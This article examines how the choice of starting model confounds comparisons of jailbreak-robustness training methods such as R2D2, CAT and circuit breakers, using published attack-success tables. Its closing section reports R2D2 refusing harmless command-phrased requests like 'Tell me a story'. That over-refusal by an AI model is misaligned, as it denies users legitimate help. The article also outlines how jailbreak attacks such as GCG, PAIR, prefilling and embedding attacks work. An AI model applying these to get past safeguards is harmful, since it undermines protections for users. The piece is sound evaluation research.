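# How the starting model affects comparisons of robustness training methods for language models

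## What is being compared when two robustness training methods are compared?

Robustness training teaches a language model to keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries to get around the refusal. Most chat models refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions, but many comply if the user wraps the request in a role-play, appends a string of odd-looking characters or supplies the first words of the answer. People call such prompts jailbreaks, and since 2024 researchers have published a series of training methods against them. They usually support a new method by reporting the share of attacks that still succeed after training.

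That number depends on both the method and the model the researchers applied it to. Models differ widely in how readily they refuse before robustness training. If one paper reports 15% for its method and another reports 20%, the gap may come from the methods, the starting models, or how each method interacts with its model.

### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model continues text fluently but has not been trained to answer as an assistant or to refuse requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on example conversations, often with a second round in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Refusal tuning adds harmful requests paired with refusals, but no attacks during training. Developers often include it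 in instruction tuning, and some skip it. Robustness training, if used, normally comes last.

Real models fit this scheme loosely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences that much later work reuses, lists the training history of the models it tests. Zephyr 7B's developers started from the pretrained Mistral 7B and tuned it for helpfulness, with no training against harmful outputs. Meta went some way beyond plain refusal tuning with its Llama 2 Chat models, putting them through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people write attacks by hand and the developers train the models on the results.

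The phrase "base model" has two senses. When Mazeika and colleagues write "Mistral 7B base", they mean the pretrained model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use the phrase in that sense once, but elsewhere use it for the instruction-tuned models they had before applying their own method. "Starting checkpoint" is a safer term for the exact released model from which a robustness training method begins. The name "Mistral 7B" alone could mean the pretrained model, the company's own Instruct version or a descendant such as Zephyr, and these have been trained quite differently.

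### Attack success rate and its judge

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Lower is safer. For N attack prompts x₁ to x_N, all aimed at a harmful behaviour y, Mazeika and colleagues define it (here as a percentage) as

ASR = (100 / N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt i and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Their benchmark has 510 behaviours, 400 of them purely textual. They let the model write 512 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), always taking the most probable next token. They fixed the length because, under the cruder phrase-matching metrics of earlier papers, changing it moved the ASR by up to 30%.

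For most behaviours, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B Chat that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4. It agreed with human labels on about 93% of their validation set. An attack counts as successful if the model tries to comply, even if it does so incompetently, for example by writing malware that would not run.

A starting checkpoint's untreated ASR is its ASR before the method under test is applied. This sets the headroom, which is how far the ASR can still fall. A model can get a low ASR by refusing everything, so a fair evaluation must also measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, papers on defences rarely evaluate the two together thoroughly.

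### The attacks

An ASR is always the ASR of some attack, and five come up repeatedly.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the model's gradients to keep substituting tokens until an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here" becomes likely. The attacker needs access to the model's weights. AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts that people wrote and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. *TERM* (2026), a defence paper, includes AutoDAN as an attack in readable language that relies less on conspicuous suffixes. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target's responses.

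The other two attacks don't rely on rewording the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model finish it, which works because a model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public, and some commercial interfaces also permit it. A model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and an embedding-space attack adjusts those numbers directly, so the input need not correspond to any text. This is an extreme test, and its result depends heavily on how much freedom the attacker has. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that without a tight limit on how many of the numbers the attacker controls, such attacks essentially always succeed, whatever the defence.

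All five attacks are ready-made, but someone who knows the defence can design an attack for it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which such adaptive attacks could bypass most existing guardrails. A low ASR against GCG is therefore evidence of robustness to GCG and similar attacks, but not necessarily to adaptive ones.

### Four robustness training methods

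R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced along with their benchmark, trains a model against GCG attacks generated during training. GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model the size of Mistral 7B, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 half-finished attacks rather than starting from scratch each time. At each training step, it draws eight attacks from the pool, improves each with five more rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Part of the pool is replaced at intervals to keep the attacks varied. Each step also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Mazeika and colleagues began from pretrained Mistral 7B, so their run taught the model to chat and to resist attacks at the same time.

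CAT (continuous adversarial training) follows the same general plan but replaces the text attack with an attack on token embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues shift the embeddings of a harmful prompt in ten small steps to make the harmful answer more likely, keeping each token's total shift within a fixed radius. They then train the model to answer "Sorry, I can't do that" to the altered prompt. Each attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, compared with 2,565 forward passes for an R2D2 attack. Training again includes ordinary conversations to preserve the model's normal behaviour. They applied CAT to five instruction-tuned models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, hoping that resistance to small shifts in embeddings would carry over to text attacks.

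CAPO, from the same paper, uses the same embedding attack with a different objective. As in preference tuning, the model learns to favour one answer over another, in this case a refusal over a harmful reply. The objective scores both answers relative to the probabilities that the unmodified starting checkpoint gives them. This discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything, so CAPO needs no separate set of ordinary conversations.

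Circuit breaker training doesn't use attacks. The method, introduced by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, changes the model's internal representations, the numbers passing through its middle layers as it reads and writes. Harmful text is fed to both the model being trained and a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. Training pushes the model's representations of that text until they are at right angles to the frozen copy's, which removes the internal state the model was using to produce the harmful answer. A second loss term keeps its representations of harmless text close to the originals. The first term has almost all the weight early in training, and the two are weighted equally by the end. When a circuit breaker is triggered, the model may produce a refusal or gibberish.

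### Taking a comparison apart

Write Y(b, m) for the ASR measured when method m has been applied to starting checkpoint b. Statisticians split a table of such numbers as follows:

Y(b, m) = μ + β(b) + τ(m) + γ(b, m) + ε(b, m)

Here μ is the average over the whole table. The checkpoint effect β(b) is how far checkpoint b's average over all the methods lies above or below μ. The method effect τ(m) is how far method m's average over all the checkpoints lies above or below μ. The method-by-checkpoint interaction γ(b, m) is the part of a method's effect that changes with the starting checkpoint. The remainder, ε(b, m), is noise.

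Now suppose one group has published method A on checkpoint 1 and another has published method B on checkpoint 2. Subtracting the first result from the second gives

Y(2, B) − Y(1, A) = [β(2) − β(1)] + [τ(B) − τ(A)] + [γ(2, B) − γ(1, A)] + [ε(2, B) − ε(1, A)]

Only the second bracket compares the methods. The first is the confound, a second difference between the two models that could explain the result credited to the method. Nobody can separate the brackets using only these two results, however many prompts each group used. If both groups had used checkpoint 1, the first bracket would be zero. The interaction would remain, as γ(1, B) − γ(1, A), so the comparison would be valid for checkpoint 1 but might not hold for other checkpoints.

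There is reason to expect a training method's effect to depend on the starting model, since three of the four methods above change their recipe with the model. Zou and colleagues add extra refusals to the harmless data for Llama-3-Instruct, which already has a refusal mechanism to preserve, and they remove the user's request from some of the harmful examples so that the model's own refusals do not interfere with training. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius of the embedding attack separately for each model, at 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr, relative to the average size of an embedding. The same method on two checkpoints is then two slightly different procedures. The training objectives of CAPO and circuit breakers are also defined relative to the starting checkpoint, so they change with it.

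Most results tables report attack success rates (ASR) to more decimal places than the noise justifies. Beyer and colleagues calculate that an ASR of 50% measured on 150 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 58%. Xhonneux and colleagues tested on 40 prompts, where the same calculation gives a margin of about 16 points either way. *TERM* tests all defences on a given model with the same attack prompts, which makes comparisons less noisy, but only within one checkpoint.

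Some of a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging, so using more prompts will not average them out. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 0.24, and starting checkpoints differ in style. When Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges over about 5.3 million answers, the disagreement between the judges varied by up to 24% from model to model, although all four models descended from Mistral 7B. They also cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues (2025) that a judge raises more false alarms on circuit-breaker models than on their baselines. That error comes with the training method and makes it look worse than it is.

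The most pessimistic audit so far is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judges against 6,642 human labels. On plain harmful requests with no attack added, the benchmark judge of Mazeika and colleagues agreed with people as little as 45% of the time for answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and up to 58% for answers from Gemma-27-B. Guessing would give 50%. These figures make the judge look less accurate than it is in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. They still show that the size of the error depends on which model wrote the answer. In the equation, such an error becomes part of β or γ and can't be distinguished from a property of the checkpoint.

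### An invented example

The numbers below are made up, and they contain no noise. Each cell is an ASR in percent.

| | No robustness training | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 30 | 8 | 15 |

Method A is better on both checkpoints, by 25 points on the first and by 7 on the second. But if the literature contains only A on checkpoint 1 and B on checkpoint 2, a reader sees 20 for A and 15 for B and wrongly concludes that B is stronger, even though both groups measured correctly and reported honestly.

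Applying the equation to the full table, with "no robustness training" as a third method, splits the 5 points into three parts. The difference in method effects is 16 points against B, which is B's average deficit over the two checkpoints. The difference in interactions adds another 6.3 points against B. The difference in checkpoint effects is 27.3 points in B's favour, because checkpoint 2 was already more likely to refuse before robustness training. The total is 16 + 6.3 − 27.3 = −5, or 5 points in B's favour.

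An obvious repair is to report the gain, the untreated ASR minus the ASR after training. In the equation, subtracting one entry in a row from another cancels μ and β(b), so the head start of a safer checkpoint drops out. What remains, apart from noise, is

gain(b, m) = [τ(none) − τ(m)] + [γ(b, none) − γ(b, m)]

and the second bracket still depends on b. In the example A gains 50 points on checkpoint 1 and 22 on checkpoint 2, while B gains 25 and 15. Comparing A on checkpoint 1 with B on checkpoint 2 now puts A ahead, as it should, but by 35 points, a margin A has on neither checkpoint. With the other pairing, A on checkpoint 2 and B on checkpoint 1, the gains are 22 and 25, and B comes out ahead again. Final ASR flatters whichever method started from the safer model. The raw gain tends to flatter the one that started from the weaker model, because there was more there to remove.

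Part of this is arithmetic. An ASR cannot go below zero, so no method can gain more than 30 points on checkpoint 2, and A cannot repeat its 50-point gain there. Whenever a method's gain on one checkpoint is larger than the starting ASR of another, its gains on the two must differ, and the table contains an interaction even if the method works the same way inside both models.

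## How readily do the usual starting checkpoints refuse before any robustness training?

The usual starting checkpoints refuse harmful requests at very different rates, so they leave robustness training different amounts of room for improvement. In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues gave a range of models 200 harmful requests with no attack added. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of them, while Zephyr 7B, a model of the same size, complied with 83%.

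### What the makers trained for

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built the Zephyr model by fine-tuning pretrained Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then used 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had scored on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. They trained the model to prefer the top-scoring answer to one of the other three, picked at random. Tunstall and colleagues state that safety was outside the scope of the work.

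They also removed some of the caution already in the data. According to the description of Zephyr-7B-beta on Replicate, a model-hosting service, removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the model's score on a chat benchmark and made it more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text on request.

"Mistral-7B-Instruct" covers three checkpoints, v0.1, v0.2 and v0.3. Mistral AI tuned v0.3 from the pretrained Mistral-7B-v0.3, according to its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3*, whereas Zephyr-7B-beta descends from Mistral-7B-v0.1. The common description of Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct as two tunings of one pretrained model is therefore only loosely true for v0.3. The listed changes from pretrained v0.2 to v0.3 are a larger vocabulary, a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and support for function calling.

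None of those changes concerns safety. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes the Instruct model as a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanisms. Mazeika and colleagues, who tested v0.2, report that Mistral AI used no specific safety measures in training it, although it refuses some egregious requests. Even less is documented about v0.1. Tunstall and colleagues list its alignment method as supervised fine-tuning in one table, but in another they enter a dash, which means the information is not public.

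Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it on conversations obtained from commercial models such as GPT-4. The original version started from the first Llama, and v1.5 starts from pretrained Llama 2, as Llama 2 Chat does. Mazeika and colleagues mention no safety step in Vicuna's training, whereas Llama 2 Chat went through the rounds of manual red teaming described earlier. Vicuna's refusals probably came from the conversations, since the commercial models that produced them also refuse.

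For several later checkpoints, the most convenient overview is Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences with its own benchmark. They tabulate how the makers aligned ten models:

- Llama-3-8B-Instruct: cleaned pretraining data, guardrails, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: "online RL". This names a type of training algorithm and leaves open whether the rewards covered harmful requests.
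- Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2: "system prompt", meaning instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation. A safeguard of that kind is not in the weights, so it disappears if a tester leaves the prompt out.
- Qwen3-235B: not disclosed.

### Model families in 2024

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models, though not every attack against every model. The table gives the attacks' success rates (ASR), in percent, against four common starting checkpoints on the 200 requests the researchers call standard behaviours. "Human jailbreaks" are prompts that people wrote and circulated online.

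| Starting checkpoint | Direct request | Human jailbreaks | PAIR | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 65.5 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 46.0 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 83.0 | 83.4 | 70.0 | 90.5 | 97.5 |

Mazeika and colleagues compared six model families, each made up of different sizes of one model that a developer trains in much the same way. Their best-known finding is that attack success rate (ASR) was stable within a family and varied widely between families. GCG succeeded on 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% of requests for the three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and on 90.0% and 87.0% for the two sizes of Vicuna. Some families were less uniform. Koala, an early chat model built on the first Llama, complied with 49.5% of direct requests at 7 billion parameters and 29.5% at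 13 billion. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

Models in a family share both pretraining data and later tuning, so this finding alone cannot show whether pretraining or tuning produces the refusals. Vicuna v1.5 7B and Llama 2 Chat 7B both start from pretrained Llama 2, yet GCG succeeds on 90.0% of requests for Vicuna and 34.5% for Llama 2 Chat. That gap must come from what the developers did after pretraining. Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct also differ sharply on direct requests, although they may not start from exactly the same pretrained release.

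The amount of safety training a developer reports is a poor predictor of how often the model refuses harmful requests. Baichuan 2's developers filtered its pretraining data, did red teaming and trained it with a reward for harmlessness. Yet the 13B version complied with 12.5% of direct requests, about the same as Vicuna 13B at 13.5%, and GCG succeeded on 87.0% of requests for both models. Starling 7B's developers trained OpenChat 3.5 further with a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Starling answered 65.0% of direct requests, compared with 50.5% for OpenChat.

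How readily a checkpoint refuses also depends on the attack. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr differ by 37 points in attack success rate on direct requests but by only 2.5 points under GCG, which nearly always succeeds on both. Llama 2 7B Chat leaves a new defence almost no room for improvement against AutoDAN but a fair amount against GCG. A paper that reports the success rate of only one attack before robustness training can therefore make two checkpoints look very similar or very different.

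### Seven newer checkpoints and two judges

HarmBench predates Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, but *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) covers all three. Niloy and Rahaman gave seven instruction-tuned models the same 250 prompts and took one answer per prompt from each model. They used 50 prompts of each of five types: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing ("for a creative writing project"), commands to override the safety instructions, and obfuscation, which hides the request in a cipher, altered spelling or another language.

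Their main judge is another language model, Phi-4-14B, which labels each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Harmful and partly harmful answers count as successes. Niloy and Rahaman also report results counting only harmful answers as successes, and results from a rule-based judge. That judge searches each answer for stock refusal wording from a prepared list. If it finds any, or if the answer has fewer than 50 characters, it records a refusal. Every other answer counts as a successful attack. All figures below are percentages.

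| Checkpoint | Direct requests, main judge | All prompts, main judge | All prompts, "harmful" only | All prompts, rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

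Mistral-7B gave at least partly harmful answers to 23 of 50 direct requests, while none of the other six models did so more than twice. Its overall ASR is 62.0%, compared with 17.2% for Llama-3-8B. With 250 prompts per model, that gap is too large for chance to explain.

The order of the models changes with the judge, however. Under the rule-based judge, Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable of the seven, with an ASR more than twice that of Llama-3-8B. Niloy and Rahaman traced this to punctuation. Their list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, but at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals contained curly ones, so the judge counted them as successful attacks. Removing those 49 from the 102 attacks counted as successful lowers the model's ASR to about 21%, well below Mistral-7B's. The main judge finds no significant difference between the two Llama models.

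The same judge erred the other way on direct requests to Mistral-7B, giving an ASR of 16% where the main judge gave 46% for the same answers. This is probably because the rule-based judge counts any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as a refusal, even if the model goes on to help.

Niloy and Rahaman have not validated their main judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge received only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it is also one of the seven models under test. After seeing the results, Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful answers as well as harmful ones. If only harmful answers count, Phi-4 moves from fifth most vulnerable to second and Llama-3.1-8B becomes the safest, but those positions rest on just seven answers for Phi-4 and one for Llama-3.1-8B.

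Mistral-7B has the highest score, or is within about a point of it, on every measure, so its weakness looks real. The order of the other six models is not settled. Niloy and Rahaman give no version number for Mistral. Their 46% on direct requests matches what Mazeika and colleagues found for v0.2, but the two studies used different prompts and judges, so the exact match is probably luck.

### Checkpoints from 2025

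Newer models do not always refuse more than older ones. Xu and colleagues ran thirteen attacks on ten models, using 200 HarmBench requests. Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 61.8%, practically the same as the 61.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 2023. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 56.6% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 41.6%. Commercial models such as o1-mini (16.8%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) had the lowest averages, but their weights are not public, so outside researchers can't use them as starting checkpoints.

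Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B-it are closer in size to the models that robustness researchers usually train. Xu and colleagues tested attack prompts written against other models on both of these and on Llama-3.2-3B. The most transferable attack succeeded about 43% of the time on average across the three targets, so its success rate on Qwen3-8B or Gemma 3 alone could be quite different.

Both 2026 studies tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral-7B-Instruct model, and both ranked them in that order from safest to most vulnerable. The gap between Qwen2.5 and Mistral was 33 points in Niloy and Rahaman's study but 5 points in Xu and colleagues'. The order can also change for individual attacks. LLM-Adaptive, which searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a word such as "Sure", succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 91% to Mistral. GPTFuzzer, which mutates existing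 jailbreak templates, succeeded on 23% for Llama-3-8B and 85% for Mistral.

### Why one checkpoint has several untreated figures

Much of the disagreement between papers comes from the prompt set. HarmBench includes 100 contextual behaviours, which pair the request with a supporting passage, such as a profile of someone the model is asked to deceive. With no attack added, Mistral-Instruct v0.2 and Zephyr both complied with 86% of these, but with 46% and 83% of the standard behaviours, respectively. Contextual requests alone would therefore make the two models look equally unsafe. The benchmark also has 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for protected text and count as successes only if the model reproduces it. Vicuna 7B's attack success rate on direct requests is 21.5% for standard behaviours, 52.0% for contextual ones and 2.0% for copyright, and its 24.3% for "all behaviours" is an average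 of the three.

A public prompt set can also end up in a model's training data. Xu and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench itself. Average ASR fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on a new set of requests chosen to overlap with it as little as possible, so the models had evidently learned to refuse more in general. If a developer has trained on such prompts, robustness training will have less room to lower the checkpoint's ASR, whether or not the model card mentions it.

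System prompts can change the ASR as much as some training methods do. Niloy and Rahaman added a reminder to refuse harmful requests, which lowered the ASR by 40 points on both models they tried, to 10% on Mistral-7B and 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Those results come from only 20 prompts per model and the faulty rule-based judge. Xu and colleagues tested a similar reminder on a larger scale. It blocked about 78% of the PAIR attacks that had worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 15% of those that had worked on Mistral-Instruct v0.2. They suggest that the reminder helps Mistral less because its safety training is weaker. If so, a paper that tests with a safety prompt will report a wider gap between these two checkpoints than a paper that tests without one.

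The chat template, the fixed markup that shows a model where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, can have a similar effect. Each maker trains with its own version. If a tester uses the wrong markup or leaves it out, the input no longer resembles the conversations in which the model learned to refuse, and the model may simply continue the text. Refusals should drop most in checkpoints with the most refusal training, since the others refuse little to begin with. This is a prediction from how the models work, and none of the three benchmark studies above varied the template to measure it.

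Researchers also run the same attack with different resources and sample answers differently. Some attacks need a helper model to write or score prompts. Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed commercial helpers with Mixtral 8x7B to save money, and noted that this can make the attacks weaker. Xu and colleagues kept each attack's original settings but capped multi-turn attacks at 20 turns. Niloy and Rahaman, unlike Mazeika and colleagues, sampled answers with a good deal of randomness and did not fix the random seed, so a second run could give different answers.

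Reported ASRs for the same model and attack can differ widely. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 under PAIR, Mazeika and colleagues report 61.0%. Xu and colleagues report 79.5% in their main results and 96.0% in their appendix on training-data exposure, both for the original model on HarmBench requests. Part of the spread may be chance, because PAIR was the second least stable of Xu and colleagues' thirteen attacks when they repeated it on the same question. ASRs for several other attacks on this model also differed between their two tables, one of them by 25 points, but the averages over all thirteen attacks were close, at about 62% and 64%.

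## Which published comparisons mix the method with the starting checkpoint?

The best-known cases involve a single model, "Zephyr 7B + R2D2", which Mazeika and colleagues trained with R2D2 and released in February 2024. Within months, the CAT and circuit breakers papers had both used it to represent adversarial training in their results. The R2D2 model started from pretrained Mistral 7B, while the models it was compared with started from instruction-tuned releases. Those results therefore don't show how much of any difference comes from the method and how much from the starting checkpoint.

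### R2D2 did not start from Zephyr

Mazeika and colleagues started their 500-step run from the pretrained model, although the resulting model's name suggests that they made Zephyr 7B more robust. They call Zephyr 7B the "natural comparison" because they built on the code that produced it and took the ordinary conversations for training from a dataset called UltraChat.

In that comparison, R2D2 has a lower ASR than Zephyr under each of the 16 text attacks across all 400 textual behaviours. GCG succeeds on 69.5% of requests to Zephyr and 5.5% of requests to R2D2, and AutoDAN on 75.0% and 17.0%. The difference is much smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG. PAIR succeeds on 58.8% of requests to Zephyr and 48.0% of requests to R2D2, and TAP, which searches a branching tree of rewritten requests, on 66.5% and 60.8%.

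Zephyr and R2D2 were both trained from Mistral 7B, so Zephyr is not R2D2's starting checkpoint. Zephyr also went through preference tuning and R2D2 did not, so the two models differ in more than their adversarial training. Comparing R2D2 with a pretrained Mistral 7B tuned on UltraChat alone would have isolated the effect of adversarial training, but the study's 33 models don't include one.

R2D2 also has no ASR for its starting checkpoint, pretrained Mistral. Mazeika and colleagues state that their benchmark does not support models that cannot follow individual instructions, which rules out that checkpoint. Any quoted gain for R2D2 therefore uses another model's ASR as the baseline.

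HarmBench's headline result compares R2D2 with a different reference model, Llama 2 7B Chat. HarmBench reports a GCG success rate of 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 5.9% for R2D2 (32.5% and 5.5% in its full results). The two models differ in pretraining, conversation data and safety training. These differences probably put R2D2 at a disadvantage, because it started from pretrained Mistral, which had no refusal training, while Llama 2 Chat had already been through red teaming. The result is decent evidence that training against GCG can protect a model from GCG better than Meta's procedure did. It is weak evidence about other attacks. PAIR succeeds on 9.3% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and 48.0% of requests to R2D2.

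Mazeika and colleagues change the reference model again when they check whether R2D2 can still hold a conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational ability out of ten, R2D2 gets 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 gets 6.5. They conclude that adversarial training can preserve general performance. They chose Mistral-Instruct because R2D2 also descends from Mistral 7B, but so does Zephyr. When Xhonneux and colleagues scored Zephyr and R2D2, Zephyr got 7.28 and R2D2 got 5.74, a gap three times as large.

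### The circuit breakers table

In June 2024 Zou and colleagues published results for three models under the heading "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2". They labelled the columns "Refusal Trained", "Adv Trained" and "+ RR", where RR is their name for circuit breaker training. The "Adv Trained" model is the downloaded R2D2, which started from pretrained Mistral, although the heading suggests that all three are versions of one checkpoint. The caption describes R2D2 as an "SFT-only" model, meaning one trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, without preference tuning, but omits its starting checkpoint.

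The table below gives some of their results and the starting checkpoint for each. All figures except MT-Bench are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. TAP-Transfer reuses prompts that TAP developed against GPT-4, and the multilingual attack uses languages other than English.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, untreated | R2D2, from pretrained Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers, from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 |
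|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (higher is better) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Multilingual | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

Someone choosing between the two trained models can rely on the averages of 31.7% and 9.8%. The circuit-breaker model is harder to jailbreak under most of these attacks and is better at conversation. But the averages don't show how much of the 22-point difference comes from the training method, because circuit breaker training started from a working assistant and R2D2 did not.

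The difference also depends on the choice of attacks. TAP-Transfer, prefilling and PAIR account for about 60% of it, while R2D2 does slightly better on GCG and the multilingual attack. The weakness against PAIR and TAP-Transfer probably comes from R2D2 itself, because it trains only against GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues had already seen the same pattern.

The conclusion about conversational ability has weaker support. The table makes it look as if adversarial training lowered Mistral-Instruct's MT-Bench score by 1.6 points, but R2D2 was not trained from Mistral-Instruct. The scores are also hard to reconcile. Mistral-Instruct v0.2 gets 6.5 in the earlier paper and 7.60 in this one, while R2D2 gets 6.0 in both. A change in scoring conditions should have changed both models' scores. Zou and colleagues may have copied R2D2's score from the earlier paper and placed it beside a new score for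 Mistral-Instruct.

The paper's text reports a decline of "over 8%", but the figures in its table give 21%. The 8% may also have come from the earlier paper, where the gap of 0.5 is 8.3% of 6.0.

The "Refusal Trained" label is misleading too, because it refers to Mistral-Instruct v0.2, which complied with 57.8% of the direct requests here. Zou and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers outperform refusal training and adversarial training, but on Mistral they compare against one model with little refusal training and one downloaded model trained against a single attack. Their Llama-3 results include no adversarially trained model for comparison.

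The same paper contains a better-matched but less noticed comparison. Zou and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and stop the answer when it looks harmful. They used the same checkpoints and training data as for circuit breakers, and set the probes' threshold so that false alarms on ordinary chats were about as frequent as for the circuit-breaker model. Averaged over five settings on Mistral, ASR was 11.2% for circuit breakers, 14.3% for the better probe and 30.7% for R2D2. Circuit breakers' lead was therefore about 3 points in the matched comparison with the probe, compared with almost 20 in the mismatched comparison with R2D2. The difference between these leads is not a clean measure of the starting checkpoint's effect, because probes and R2D2 are different defences and the attackers in this test did not know about the probe.

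### CAT and CAPO against R2D2

In a comparison published in May 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues compared CAT applied to Zephyr-7B-beta with R2D2, which they describe as pretrained Mistral 7B trained with the R2D2 algorithm. They report in the text that PAIR succeeds on 40% of the prompts for R2D2 and 10% for CAT.

Their full results give R2D2 60% instead of 40%. The higher figure fits better with the other two papers, which report 57.5% (on the 200 standard behaviours) and 59.9%. The 40% may be the share of attacks that failed. The same table labels the trained Zephyr "CAPO". This must be a slip, because elsewhere the paper lists Zephyr only among the models trained with CAT. Whether the difference is 30 points or 50, it is too large to be due to chance, even with 40 prompts.

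The two models are closer on the other measures. AutoDAN failed on every prompt against both, and GCG succeeded twice against the CAT model and never against R2D2. The CAT model scored 5.51 on MT-Bench, slightly below R2D2's 5.74, although it started from a checkpoint that scored 7.28. The starting checkpoint probably doesn't explain CAT's lead under PAIR, since PAIR succeeded 87.5% of the time against untreated Zephyr, which CAT started from.

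The comparison between CAPO and R2D2 is much more confounded by the starting model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained CAPO on Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, which are smaller than R2D2's starting model and come from other developers, and reported that the resulting models were considerably more robust to PAIR than R2D2. After CAPO, PAIR succeeded on 12.5% of prompts for Gemma and none for Phi-3-mini, against 60% for R2D2. But both models were already more robust to PAIR than R2D2 before any robustness training, with attack success rates of 27.5% for Gemma and 40% for Phi-3-mini.

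### Refusing "Tell me a story"

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2 refuses many harmless requests, which its published scores had not shown. Harmful requests in the usual training sets are mostly commands, such as "Tell me how to...". The researchers wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style, including ones for a chocolate cake recipe and the rules of soccer, and checked by hand whether each model answered. Untreated Zephyr answered all 40, while R2D2 answered 17 (42.5%). Their table gives 99% for the CAT version of Zephyr, which is not a possible percentage of 40 requests but must mean that it refused at most one or so.

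R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but told the story when the request began with "Could you please". It also refused a command to explain how to build a bomb but complied with the polite version.

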